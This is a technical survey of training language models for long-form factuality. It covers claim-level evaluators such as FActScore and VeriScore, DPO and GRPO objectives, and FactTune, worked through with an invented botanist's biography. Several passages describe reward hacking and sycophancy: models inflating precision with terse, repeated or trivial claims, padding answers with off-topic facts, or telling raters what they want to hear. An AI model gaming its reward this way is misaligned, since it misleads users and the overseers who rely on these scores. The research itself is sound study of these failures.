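# Fine-grained factuality rewards and preference data for long-form language model generation

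## Background: factual errors in long answers and training by comparison

Long-form generation is the use of a language model to write answers of a paragraph or more, such as a biography or an explanation of a disease. Such an answer contains many factual statements, and usually some are false. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the model presents it as fact but it is false or unsupported by the source used to check it. Since 2023, several groups have tried to reduce hallucination by training on comparisons between answers. The model writes several answers to one question, an automatic evaluator scores each one by checking its statements, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

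### One biography, six claims

Suppose someone asks for a short biography of Ilse Varga, an invented botanist, and the model replies: "Ilse Varga was a botanist from Graz. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931. She catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps. She died in Paris." Suppose also that Varga took her doctorate in 1934 and died in Linz, and that the rest of the reply is correct.

| Sentence | Claim | Verdict |
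|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varga was a botanist | true |
| 1 | Varga came from Graz | true |
| 2 | Varga took a doctorate in Vienna | true |
| 2 | The doctorate dates from 1931 | false |
| 3 | Varga catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps | true |
| 4 | Varga died in Paris | false |

Marking this whole answer wrong would equate it with pure invention, and marking it right would overlook two errors. Judging each sentence works better, but the second sentence has the right city and the wrong year, so a strict checker fails the whole sentence and the answer scores two out of four. Claim-level judgment splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each claim separately. Factual precision is the share of those claims that the evaluator finds supported, here 4/6, or 67%. The detail level is the number of supported claims, here 4.

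In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored biographies in this way against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT's factual precision was 58% overall, falling from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so every method that trains on thousands of answers needs an automatic evaluator. Newer models still make factual errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that 61.9% of the claims were incorrect in long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, though they used different questions and a different evaluator.

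Precision alone is a poor target because an answer can score perfectly while saying very little. The reply "Ilse Varga was a botanist" has a precision of 100% but a detail level of 1. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score favours models that say little or often decline to answer.

### Why ordinary training does not select for truth

A model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, show the trouble with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right. But if the training text happens to phrase the answer differently, and the model gave that phrasing a probability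 of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand replies, many of them naming the wrong city, has a loss of only 6.9. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

Clean data would not solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still produce errors. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. Then they show that

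$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the model's rate of erroneous output and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after this first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier does badly on them, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

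*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which derived the first version of the bound, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The bound also doesn't apply to a model that always replies "I don't know", though such a model is a bad model of language. Later training could therefore, in principle, remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the reverse, because most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance, so a model scores better by guessing.

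A later stage of training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. This training favours accuracy only to the extent that raters notice it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers for overall quality and another marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also overlooked more factual errors in assertively worded answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's beliefs to a correct one.

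Later work has mostly supported this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. On average, these people rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100. But of the twelve text features analysed, length had the strongest association with their ratings of the answers, and they perceived longer answers as more factual. The study did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate. In the experiments of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top ratings above 80% and made unverified claims more frequent. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, and that the largest gaps often occur where agreement is appropriate. Human preference data is better described as a weak and uneven signal for truth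 than as data that teaches models to flatter.

### The shared objective

Most of the methods in this field keep the machinery of RLHF and replace the human judgment with a factuality score. The machinery maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here x is a question from the collection D, y is an answer, and r(x,y) is its reward. The policy π_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen earlier copy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models match and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit quirks of the reward.

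The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this form to prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's answers. Training can therefore turn a small bias in the raters into a larger one in the model.

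The theorem also applies to a factuality reward. Let r be factual precision and β be 0.1, and suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the six-claim biography (reward 4/6 ≈ 0.67) and the bare sentence "Ilse Varga was a botanist" (reward 1). The best policy then writes the bare sentence 28 times as often, since exp((1 − 4/6)/0.1) ≈ 28. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Here it follows from the objective, even if the evaluator makes no errors.

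### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue this objective without training a reward model. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then solve the formula for the best policy for r, which expresses the reward through the policy itself. An awkward normalizing term cancels in the difference, and what remains is a loss on preference pairs:

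$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Each preference pair consists of a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l to the same question x, and the expectation averages over all pairs in the data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and π_θ, π_ref and β have the same meanings as above. The log-ratio ρ(y) measures how much more likely an answer y is under the policy than under the reference model. The loss falls as ρ(y_w) increases relative to ρ(y_l).

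A second biography completes the pair: "Ilse Varga was a chemist. She catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps. She taught in Munich." Only the claim about mosses is true, so precision is 1/3 and the first biography becomes the preferred answer. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If one training step adds 0.05 to the log-probability of each of the four preferred sentences and subtracts 0.10 from each of the three dispreferred ones, the log-ratios become +0.20 and −0.30. With β = 0.1, the term inside σ is 0.05, and the loss drops to 0.668. Given the text before it, each sentence of the first biography is now about 5% more likely, and each sentence of the second about 10% less likely. The next step gives this pair slightly less weight, because DPO weights a pair by how far the policy is from ranking it correctly.

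A real training step can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so changing the preferred answer's by −0.10 and the other's by −0.60 lowers the loss as much as any other change that widens the gap by 0.50. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and the lost probability can go to text that nobody wanted. In one of their experiments, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, as two biographies of the same person may well have.

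### The credit problem

Among the sentences that the worked step made more likely is "She died in Paris", which is false. Among those it made less likely is the sentence about mosses, which is true, and which the same step promoted in the other biography. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, trace this to the arithmetic of the loss. The log-ratio of an answer with N sentences s_1 to s_N is a sum over its sentences,

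$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i|x,s_{1\ldots i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i|x,s_{1\ldots i-1})}$$

and one label on the whole answer gives every term the same sign. Their remedy leaves the wrongly credited sentences out of the sum.

Whole-answer labels can still work because false claims appear more often in dispreferred answers than in preferred ones. Over many pairs, the updates that reinforce false claims or discourage true ones therefore partly cancel. The remainder adds noise to training, which should be worst where both answers mix true and false claims and their scores are close.

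### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Pairs throw away the size of the difference between two scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, works with the scores directly. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and answer i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

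where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It limits the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty. Older methods needed a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. In GRPO the group average takes its place.

Suppose the two Varga biographies are in a group with two others whose precision is 50%. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.118, so the first biography gets an advantage of +1.41, the second gets −1.41, and the others get zero. The basic version of GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) the advantage of its whole answer, so "She died in Paris" again gets full credit. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version with a separate reward for each reasoning step, an early example of assigning credit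 to smaller parts of an answer.

Two properties of the formula matter for factuality. First, dividing by the standard deviation removes scale. Precisions of 51%, 49%, 50% and 50% would produce the same advantages as a proportionally wider spread, even if the differences were only evaluator error. Second, the original objective averages over the tokens of each answer, so a 400-token answer receives half the penalty per token of an equally bad 200-token answer. *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO, whose designers identified a bias towards longer responses. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so such a bias can change how detailed answers are for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

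### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected before training begins. DPO in its original form is offline. In online training, the current model writes new answers throughout training, and those answers are scored. GRPO works this way, and DPO can too. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Pairs written by the starting model are on-policy at first, but become less so as training changes the model. In the theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that never appears in the data provides no preference signal. Offline training therefore doesn't correct a new kind of error that emerges partway through.

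Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, held the loss fixed and varied only where the answers came from. Online training gave better results at the same KL distance from the reference model on four datasets of general human preferences. Both kinds of training eventually made the model worse as it drifted further. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found online DPO about equal to GRPO and both well ahead of offline DPO. A scheme that uses less compute by refreshing the samples only occasionally came close to the online methods. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise reports steady gains from on-policy DPO, whereas existing methods may degrade over repeated rounds. Online training for factuality is slow because the evaluator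 has to check every new answer while training waits.

### Distribution shift

Fresh samples do not help with kinds of questions that are absent from training. Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of questions used in training, called in-domain, and those the model receives later, called out-of-domain. Tian and colleagues used requests for biographies and medical questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" For a model trained only on the biographies, a request for a new person's biography is still in-domain because only the name changes, but the stroke question is out-of-domain. Learning to leave out doubtful dates and prizes is of little use for listing symptoms, and a gain measured on new biographies does not show whether the model's medical answers have become more accurate.

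## How automatic evaluators score a long answer claim by claim

The verdicts on the two Varga biographies relied on knowing the truth in advance. An automatic evaluator has to find evidence for each claim and then judge it, and it can make mistakes at either step. Training passes those mistakes on to the model, because the verdicts become its labels or rewards. Most evaluators in this field are variants of FActScore, the metric that Min and colleagues built for biographies.

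### FActScore step by step

FActScore first splits the answer into atomic claims. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, do this one sentence at a time. For each claim, a retrieval system picks five passages of at most 256 tokens each from the Wikipedia page of the person the answer describes. A second language model, the verifier, receives the passages and the claim, followed by the words "True or False?", and the verdict is whichever word the model gives the higher probability. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims judged true. A model's overall score is the mean precision over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count.

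This average makes sense only under three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but two annotators still disagreed over whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia calls him one, but the metal detector he patented already existed.

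To test the automatic version, Min and colleagues hired freelancers to label InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI's biographies of 183 people. PerplexityAI is a system that searches the web. The average biography contained between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system. Two people labelled each biography in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. At $4 per biography, labelling ten answers to each of 1,000 questions would cost $40,000.

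The table compares two automatic verifiers with the human labels. The F1 score measures how well a verifier finds unsupported claims, combining the share of its rejections that were correct with the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The score uses the claims as humans split them from the text. The LLaMA verifier, a small open model, was combined with a second test of how predictable the claim's words were given text from Wikipedia, and a claim had to pass both to count as supported.

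| Writer of the biographies | Precision, human labels | Precision, ChatGPT verifier | F1, ChatGPT verifier | Precision, LLaMA verifier | F1, LLaMA verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 87.5 | 41.1% | 83.2 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 80.2 | 58.7% | 70.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 65.8 | 61.6% | 53.3 |

For the first two systems, the LLaMA verifier estimates the average better, even though it is worse at judging single claims. It wrongly accepts some claims and wrongly rejects others, so its errors cancel in the average, whereas the ChatGPT verifier mostly errs by accepting unsupported claims. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for these averages, using the better verifier for each system. That is accurate enough to rank models on hundreds of questions, but a preference pair compares only two answers, so far fewer errors can cancel.

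F1 also falls as the model writing the answers improves. Part of the drop occurs because unsupported claims are harder to find when there are fewer of them, and the F1 of random guessing falls from 52 to 26 across the same three systems. But the drop still means an evaluator's rejections may become less trustworthy as training succeeds.

### Evidence from the web: SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore needs a Wikipedia page that matches the question, so it can't be used for most questions. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), uses Google Search instead. In the version that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, GPT-3.5 checks each claim against the search results. Before searching, SAFE replaces vague references that a search engine can't resolve, such as "She" in "She died in Paris", and then discards claims that look irrelevant to the question.

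*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found problems with both additions. GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another. The relevance check removed 11% of a sample of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. The paper also points out that SAFE's designers validated it only on FActScore's biographies, although they applied it to questions on 38 topics. Its agreement with people on biographies is weak evidence of its accuracy on, say, medicine or law.

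VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the time and place details needed to identify it. The extracting model sees the question, up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it, so it can write "Ilse Varga died in Paris" on the first attempt. Each claim then serves as a search query, and a verifier judges the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aimed for a faster metric, started from VeriScore because VeriScore suits more kinds of text than its predecessors.

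Three annotators compared the claim lists of SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts. Of their 360 judgments, only 26 favoured SAFE. To test the verdicts, Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results. The three annotators agreed completely on 82% of the 50 claims they all labelled. GPT-4o, the best balanced automatic verifier, reached an F1 of 0.84 overall and 0.73 on unsupported claims.

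Human annotators judged 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted and the remaining 42% inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Song and colleagues searched further for evidence on 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one from the full web page and found weak evidence against another, but most of the rest stayed undecided. A model trained on VeriScore's verdicts therefore learns mainly to avoid claims that a search snippet cannot confirm, some of which are true.

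Automatic checking by prompting commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 GPT-4o answers, or about $2.60 per answer, compared with $4 for a person to check a biography. To lower the cost, Song and colleagues trained open models to do the same work. A later version, built for use in training, cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

### Sentence verdicts: ANAH-v2

An evaluator can also judge whole sentences without splitting them into claims. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this in three steps. Given a question, a sentence and a reference document, the model first decides whether the sentence states any checkable fact. If so, it copies out the relevant parts of the document, then labels the sentence as free of hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable.

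The human labels came from *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset of about 12,000 English and Chinese sentences. Each answer typically took 20 minutes of human work. Gu and colleagues expanded the dataset by self-training. Their annotator model labelled each new answer several times, and they kept the majority label and trained a new annotator on the enlarged set. After two rounds, the set held 822,520 sentences, and the annotator's accuracy on held-out ANAH data had risen from 84.9% to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. ANAH's own test set had about 1,560 sentences.

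These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the automatic annotators perform, because GPT-4 drafted the labels before people corrected them, and Gu and colleagues observe that people tended to leave the drafts unchanged. The automatic annotators also depend heavily on the document. Without one, the accuracy of ANAH's 20-billion-parameter model fell from about 81% to about 60%.

Ji and colleagues published full error counts for that model. It rejected 80 of 889 sound sentences (9%) and accepted 139 of 646 hallucinated ones (22%). Like the ChatGPT verifier in FActScore, it was more likely to miss an error than to raise a false alarm.

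### How splitting and lost context change the score

In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) scored biographies from 12 language models, released by Min and colleagues, and varied only how the evaluator prepared and presented the claims. Average precision was 33.0% with plain splitting and 46.0% when a model rewrote each claim to stand on its own. The highest-scoring variant, which rewrote the sentences before splitting them and also showed the verifier the context, gave 61.5%.

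A claim can be hard to verify without context, but adding context can introduce errors. For example, splitting "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema" produces the claim "He was a director", which doesn't identify "he". Filling in the context turns this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The verifier now has to reject the claim, even though Tarantino is a director, because the added context includes a false detail. DnDScore addresses this by showing the verifier both versions and asking it to judge only the information in the short one. This raised the scores, though a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

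Some claims lose their meaning when split further. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's karate victory "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An evaluator can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking that one led to the other. Such sentences are common outside biographies. VeriScore's claims from answers to explanatory questions averaged 12 words, while FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7.

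Splitting an answer into claims can also count one mistake several times, so the number of rejected claims can overstate the number of separate errors. For example, an answer might wrongly credit an actress with a role in a series and then add that the series aired on television. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such follow-up claims as irrelevant, whether or not they were true, and these claims lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Errors also tended to follow earlier errors in ANAH's English data, where a sentence had a 58.5% chance of being hallucinated if an earlier sentence in the answer was, and a 14.6% chance otherwise.

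### Missing documents and mistaken verdicts

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their ChatGPT verifier had judged wrongly. In 70% of the cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. In another 17%, an unrelated passage misled the verifier, and in only 3% did it have the right passage and still judge wrongly. Better retrieval can't fix all of these errors, because refuting the claim that an actor appeared in some film may require reading the whole page. Verifiers also rely on their own associations. Without its second test, which measures how predictable a claim's words are, the LLaMA verifier accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of the name, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as Canadian. The second test correctly rejected the claim.

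Sometimes the source is incomplete. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and found 3 of them confirmed elsewhere on the web. The choice of source affects the count of unsupported claims more than the count of supported ones. When *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE on Wikipedia instead of Google, the number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the number found using Google, while the correlation for unsupported claims was 0.82.

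Legal citations show how large the effect can get. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked whether each statute they cited appeared in a database of citations from court decisions. When the database covered about 33,000 decisions, 15–21% of the citations counted as false. Ten weeks later it covered 58 million decisions, and the same 400 answers had a false-citation rate of 0.1–1.1%. The ranking of the four models also changed.

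An independent register of legislation showed which version was right. All 54 citations that the sparse database had flagged were real statute articles. The dense database flagged four, of which two don't exist, one does, and one might be a repealed provision. Neither database reliably separated the four models. With the dense one, their scores were too close together to distinguish with 100 questions.

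As a training signal, the sparse database would have rewarded models for citing statutes that courts cite often, since those are most likely to appear in a small sample of decisions. The training scores would not have revealed this bias. Ovcharov also built preference pairs by corrupting verified citations, and the trained model told real citations from corrupted ones 99.7% of the time. Ovcharov warns against reading much into that figure, because the surface form of the citations usually shows which ones are corrupted.

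### When evaluator errors reverse a preference pair

A revised version of the first Varga biography could change only the date of the doctorate, from 1931 to the correct 1934. The revision would have five true claims out of six, and the original has four. If the evaluator finds no page that mentions 1934 and rejects that claim, both versions score 4/6 and there is no preference pair to train on. If it also accepts 1931, the original scores 5/6 and the revision 4/6, so DPO trains the model towards the wrong year.

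A simple calculation shows how often this would happen in longer answers. In this example, each answer has 20 claims, and the better answer has 15 true ones. The evaluator rejects 10% of the true claims and accepts 20% of the false ones, which are roughly the error rates of ANAH's annotator on sentences. If the errors are independent, it ranks the two answers as follows.

| True claims in the worse answer | Correct order | Tie | Reversed order |
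|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 13 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 92% | 5% | 3% |

When the difference is one claim, about a third of the pairs left after dropping ties are mislabeled. Real errors are not fully independent. If both answers contain the same claim and the evaluator misjudges it in the same way, the error cancels, so pairs with much text in common are mislabeled less often than the table suggests. Errors can also be systematic, for example when the evaluator tends to reject obscure facts, and collecting more pairs doesn't average these out.

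One defence is to use only pairs with a wide score gap, which leaves less training data. Another is to check each preference with a second metric. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, for one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The model wrote two similarly worded summaries of each source text, and two lightweight metrics scored both. One metric compared the meaning of the sentences, and the other tested whether the source text implies the summary. A pair entered the DPO training data only if both metrics preferred the same summary.

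Converting scores to preferences first avoids combining two different scales in one formula. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factual consistency for models ranging from BART (406 million parameters) to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They measured these gains with metrics other than the two used to choose the pairs, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned the quirks of those two metrics.

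In the one-claim row of the table, requiring two independent evaluators to agree would cut the share of wrong labels from 34% to 21% but keep only 37% of the pairs. The improvement depends on that independence. Summarization is a favourable case because the evaluators have the source text. If two evaluators of open-ended answers relied on the same search engine, they would miss the same documents, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

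### Trivial claims, repetition and the problem of recall

A model can also raise its precision by making obvious or repeated claims, even when the evaluator makes no errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Core* that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times earns a perfect score. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80% precision without conveying substantial knowledge. The evaluator can have a similar effect when it splits a sentence into overlapping claims. SAFE, for example, extracted from one sentence that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

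Core is a filter that sits between splitting and verification. It chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no chosen claim may imply another. Most of the chosen claims must also follow from the text they came from. The weight of a claim c is

$$w(c) = \min_{h\in H}\,\big[-\log P(c\,|\,h)\big]$$

where H is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and P(c|h) is a model's estimate of how likely c is given h. Unsurprising claims get a weight near zero. Take the claims that Varga was a person, a scientist and a botanist, and that she died in Paris. Plain precision is 3/4. Being a botanist implies the first two and is more informative, so Core keeps only that claim and the one about Paris, and precision drops to 1/2.

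The filter has little effect on precision scores for ordinary text. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to the FActScore biographies, the number of claims per biography fell from 43 to 24, but average precision fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Redundant claims seem fairly harmless until something selects for them, as training with precision as the reward does.

Even a filtered precision score ignores what an answer leaves out. SAFE and VeriScore address this with a measure called F1@K. If S of an answer's |A| claims are supported, then

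$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is zero when S is zero. The stand-in for recall, R, reaches its maximum once the answer has K supported claims. The effect is considerable. On one set of questions GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 had the highest precision of the 16 models that Song and colleagues tested, at 90.8%, but its answers were short and its F1@K was 64.7. GPT-4o had a precision of 85.4% and an F1@K of 86.7.

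Choosing K is difficult. SAFE bases it on the answer length that people prefer, while VeriScore uses the median number of claims that the tested models produced, so adding a few models that make many claims lowers the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, but runs it with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims. Scores from studies with different values of K or different verifiers are therefore not directly comparable. F1@K also penalizes short answers even when they are appropriate. On questions that mostly needed brief replies, Claude 3 Haiku scored 77.9 and GPT-4o scored 58.2, although a slightly larger share of GPT-4o's claims was supported.

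More fundamentally, K is a number of claims and doesn't specify which claims the answer should contain. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. Repeating a true claim raises S, which raises both precision and R. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing evaluators cannot reliably calculate recall because it is so hard to find every relevant fact for a question. In an early training run, their model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct facts about immigration law, an answer that rates very highly on both precision and the number of supported claims.

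### The recurring test sets

Studies of factuality training report results on a few shared question sets. One is Biography, which comes from FActScore. Each prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The set covers 183 people with human labels and 500 others for automatic evaluation. The names range from famous to very obscure, which makes the set hard.

LongFact consists of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Each question is about a specific object or a concept and calls for an answer of several paragraphs. Most studies use the questions about objects, often a selection of 250. FAVA has 200 queries that require knowledge from multiple sources. Chen and colleagues use 141 of these queries and also test on FactBench, another collection of questions that call for long factual answers.

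The sets differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o's precision, as measured by VeriScore, was 85.4% on LongFact and 53.5% on Biography, so a five-point gain would mean about a third fewer unsupported claims on LongFact and about a tenth fewer on Biography. Model rankings also vary with the kind of question. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on biographies doesn't necessarily predict its score on explanatory questions, and they recommend testing on several kinds of question.

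## FactTune: ranking whole answers by their share of correct claims

Many methods for factuality training sample several answers to each question, score the claims in every answer, and use DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Tian and colleagues introduced this method in November 2023 and called the resulting models FactTune. Later work built on it directly. For example, *FactAlign* describes FLAME, another method from 2024, as a combination of FactTune with open-domain prompts.

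Professional fact-checkers would have needed about 444 hours to check the 2,960 biographies in FactTune's training data, at about nine minutes each. FactTune uses the evaluator only during training. Afterwards, the model answers questions without searching or checking anything.

### Forty-five pairs from ten answers

GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, which asked for biographies of well-known people or information about common medical conditions. Every person and condition had a Wikipedia page. The training set covered 296 people, with one prompt each, and 150 conditions, with six prompts each. Llama-1-7B, a small open model from Meta, then wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each medical prompt.

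A set of n answers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and FactTune uses all of them except ties. Before ties drop out, this gives

$$296\times\binom{10}{2}=296\times 45=13{,}320 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 900\times\binom{6}{2}=900\times 15=13{,}500$$

pairs for the two datasets. The medical prompts get fewer answers each so that the two totals come out about equal. In the revised version that Tian and colleagues published in 2024, the training set has 288 people and therefore 12,960 biography pairs.

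Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model to imitate all the sampled answers, whatever their scores, and DPO then continues from the SFT model. The SFT model serves as a baseline because it was trained on the same answers but not on their ranking. The Llama-2 experiments apparently reused answers generated by Llama-1, in which case the answers were not on-policy for Llama-2.

Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so using every pair yields 4.5 pairs per biography, though the expensive evaluator scores each biography only once. Using every pair also determines how strongly training pushes on each answer. If there are no ties, the answer ranked k-th out of n is preferred in n−k of its pairs and rejected in k−1. DPO's first update weights all pairs equally, so the net push on that answer is proportional to n+1−2k. For ten biographies, this value is +9 for the best, +1 and −1 for the middle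 two, and −9 for the worst. All-pairs DPO therefore starts out much like GRPO, but with ranks instead of scores.

Pairs with close scores therefore count as much as pairs with a clear winner, even though the evaluator is most likely to put the close ones in the wrong order. The pairs also share answers, so badly misjudging one biography can reverse as many as nine pairs.

For a DPO baseline in later work, Chen and colleagues kept at most one pair per prompt instead of using all pairs, choosing the one with the widest gap in precision. The gap had to exceed ten percentage points, and the two answers had to be within about 10% of each other in length. This left 3,700 pairs. The length condition matters because, if shorter answers tend to have higher precision, training on all pairs teaches the model to be brief.

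### Scoring against Wikipedia or against the model's own answers

FactTune-FS ranks answers by their factual precision under FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a fine-tuned Llama-1-7B model checking them against Wikipedia.

FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") scores answers without an external reference. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before, then turns each one into a question. Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and a matching rule groups the answers that agree. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the whole answer's score is the average over all its claims.

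Take the sentence "She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931" from the invented biography of Ilse Varga. One of its claims becomes the question "In what year did Ilse Varga take her doctorate?" Suppose the model answers 1934 twelve times, 1931 six times and 1929 twice. The largest group has 12 of the 20 answers, so the claim scores 0.60.

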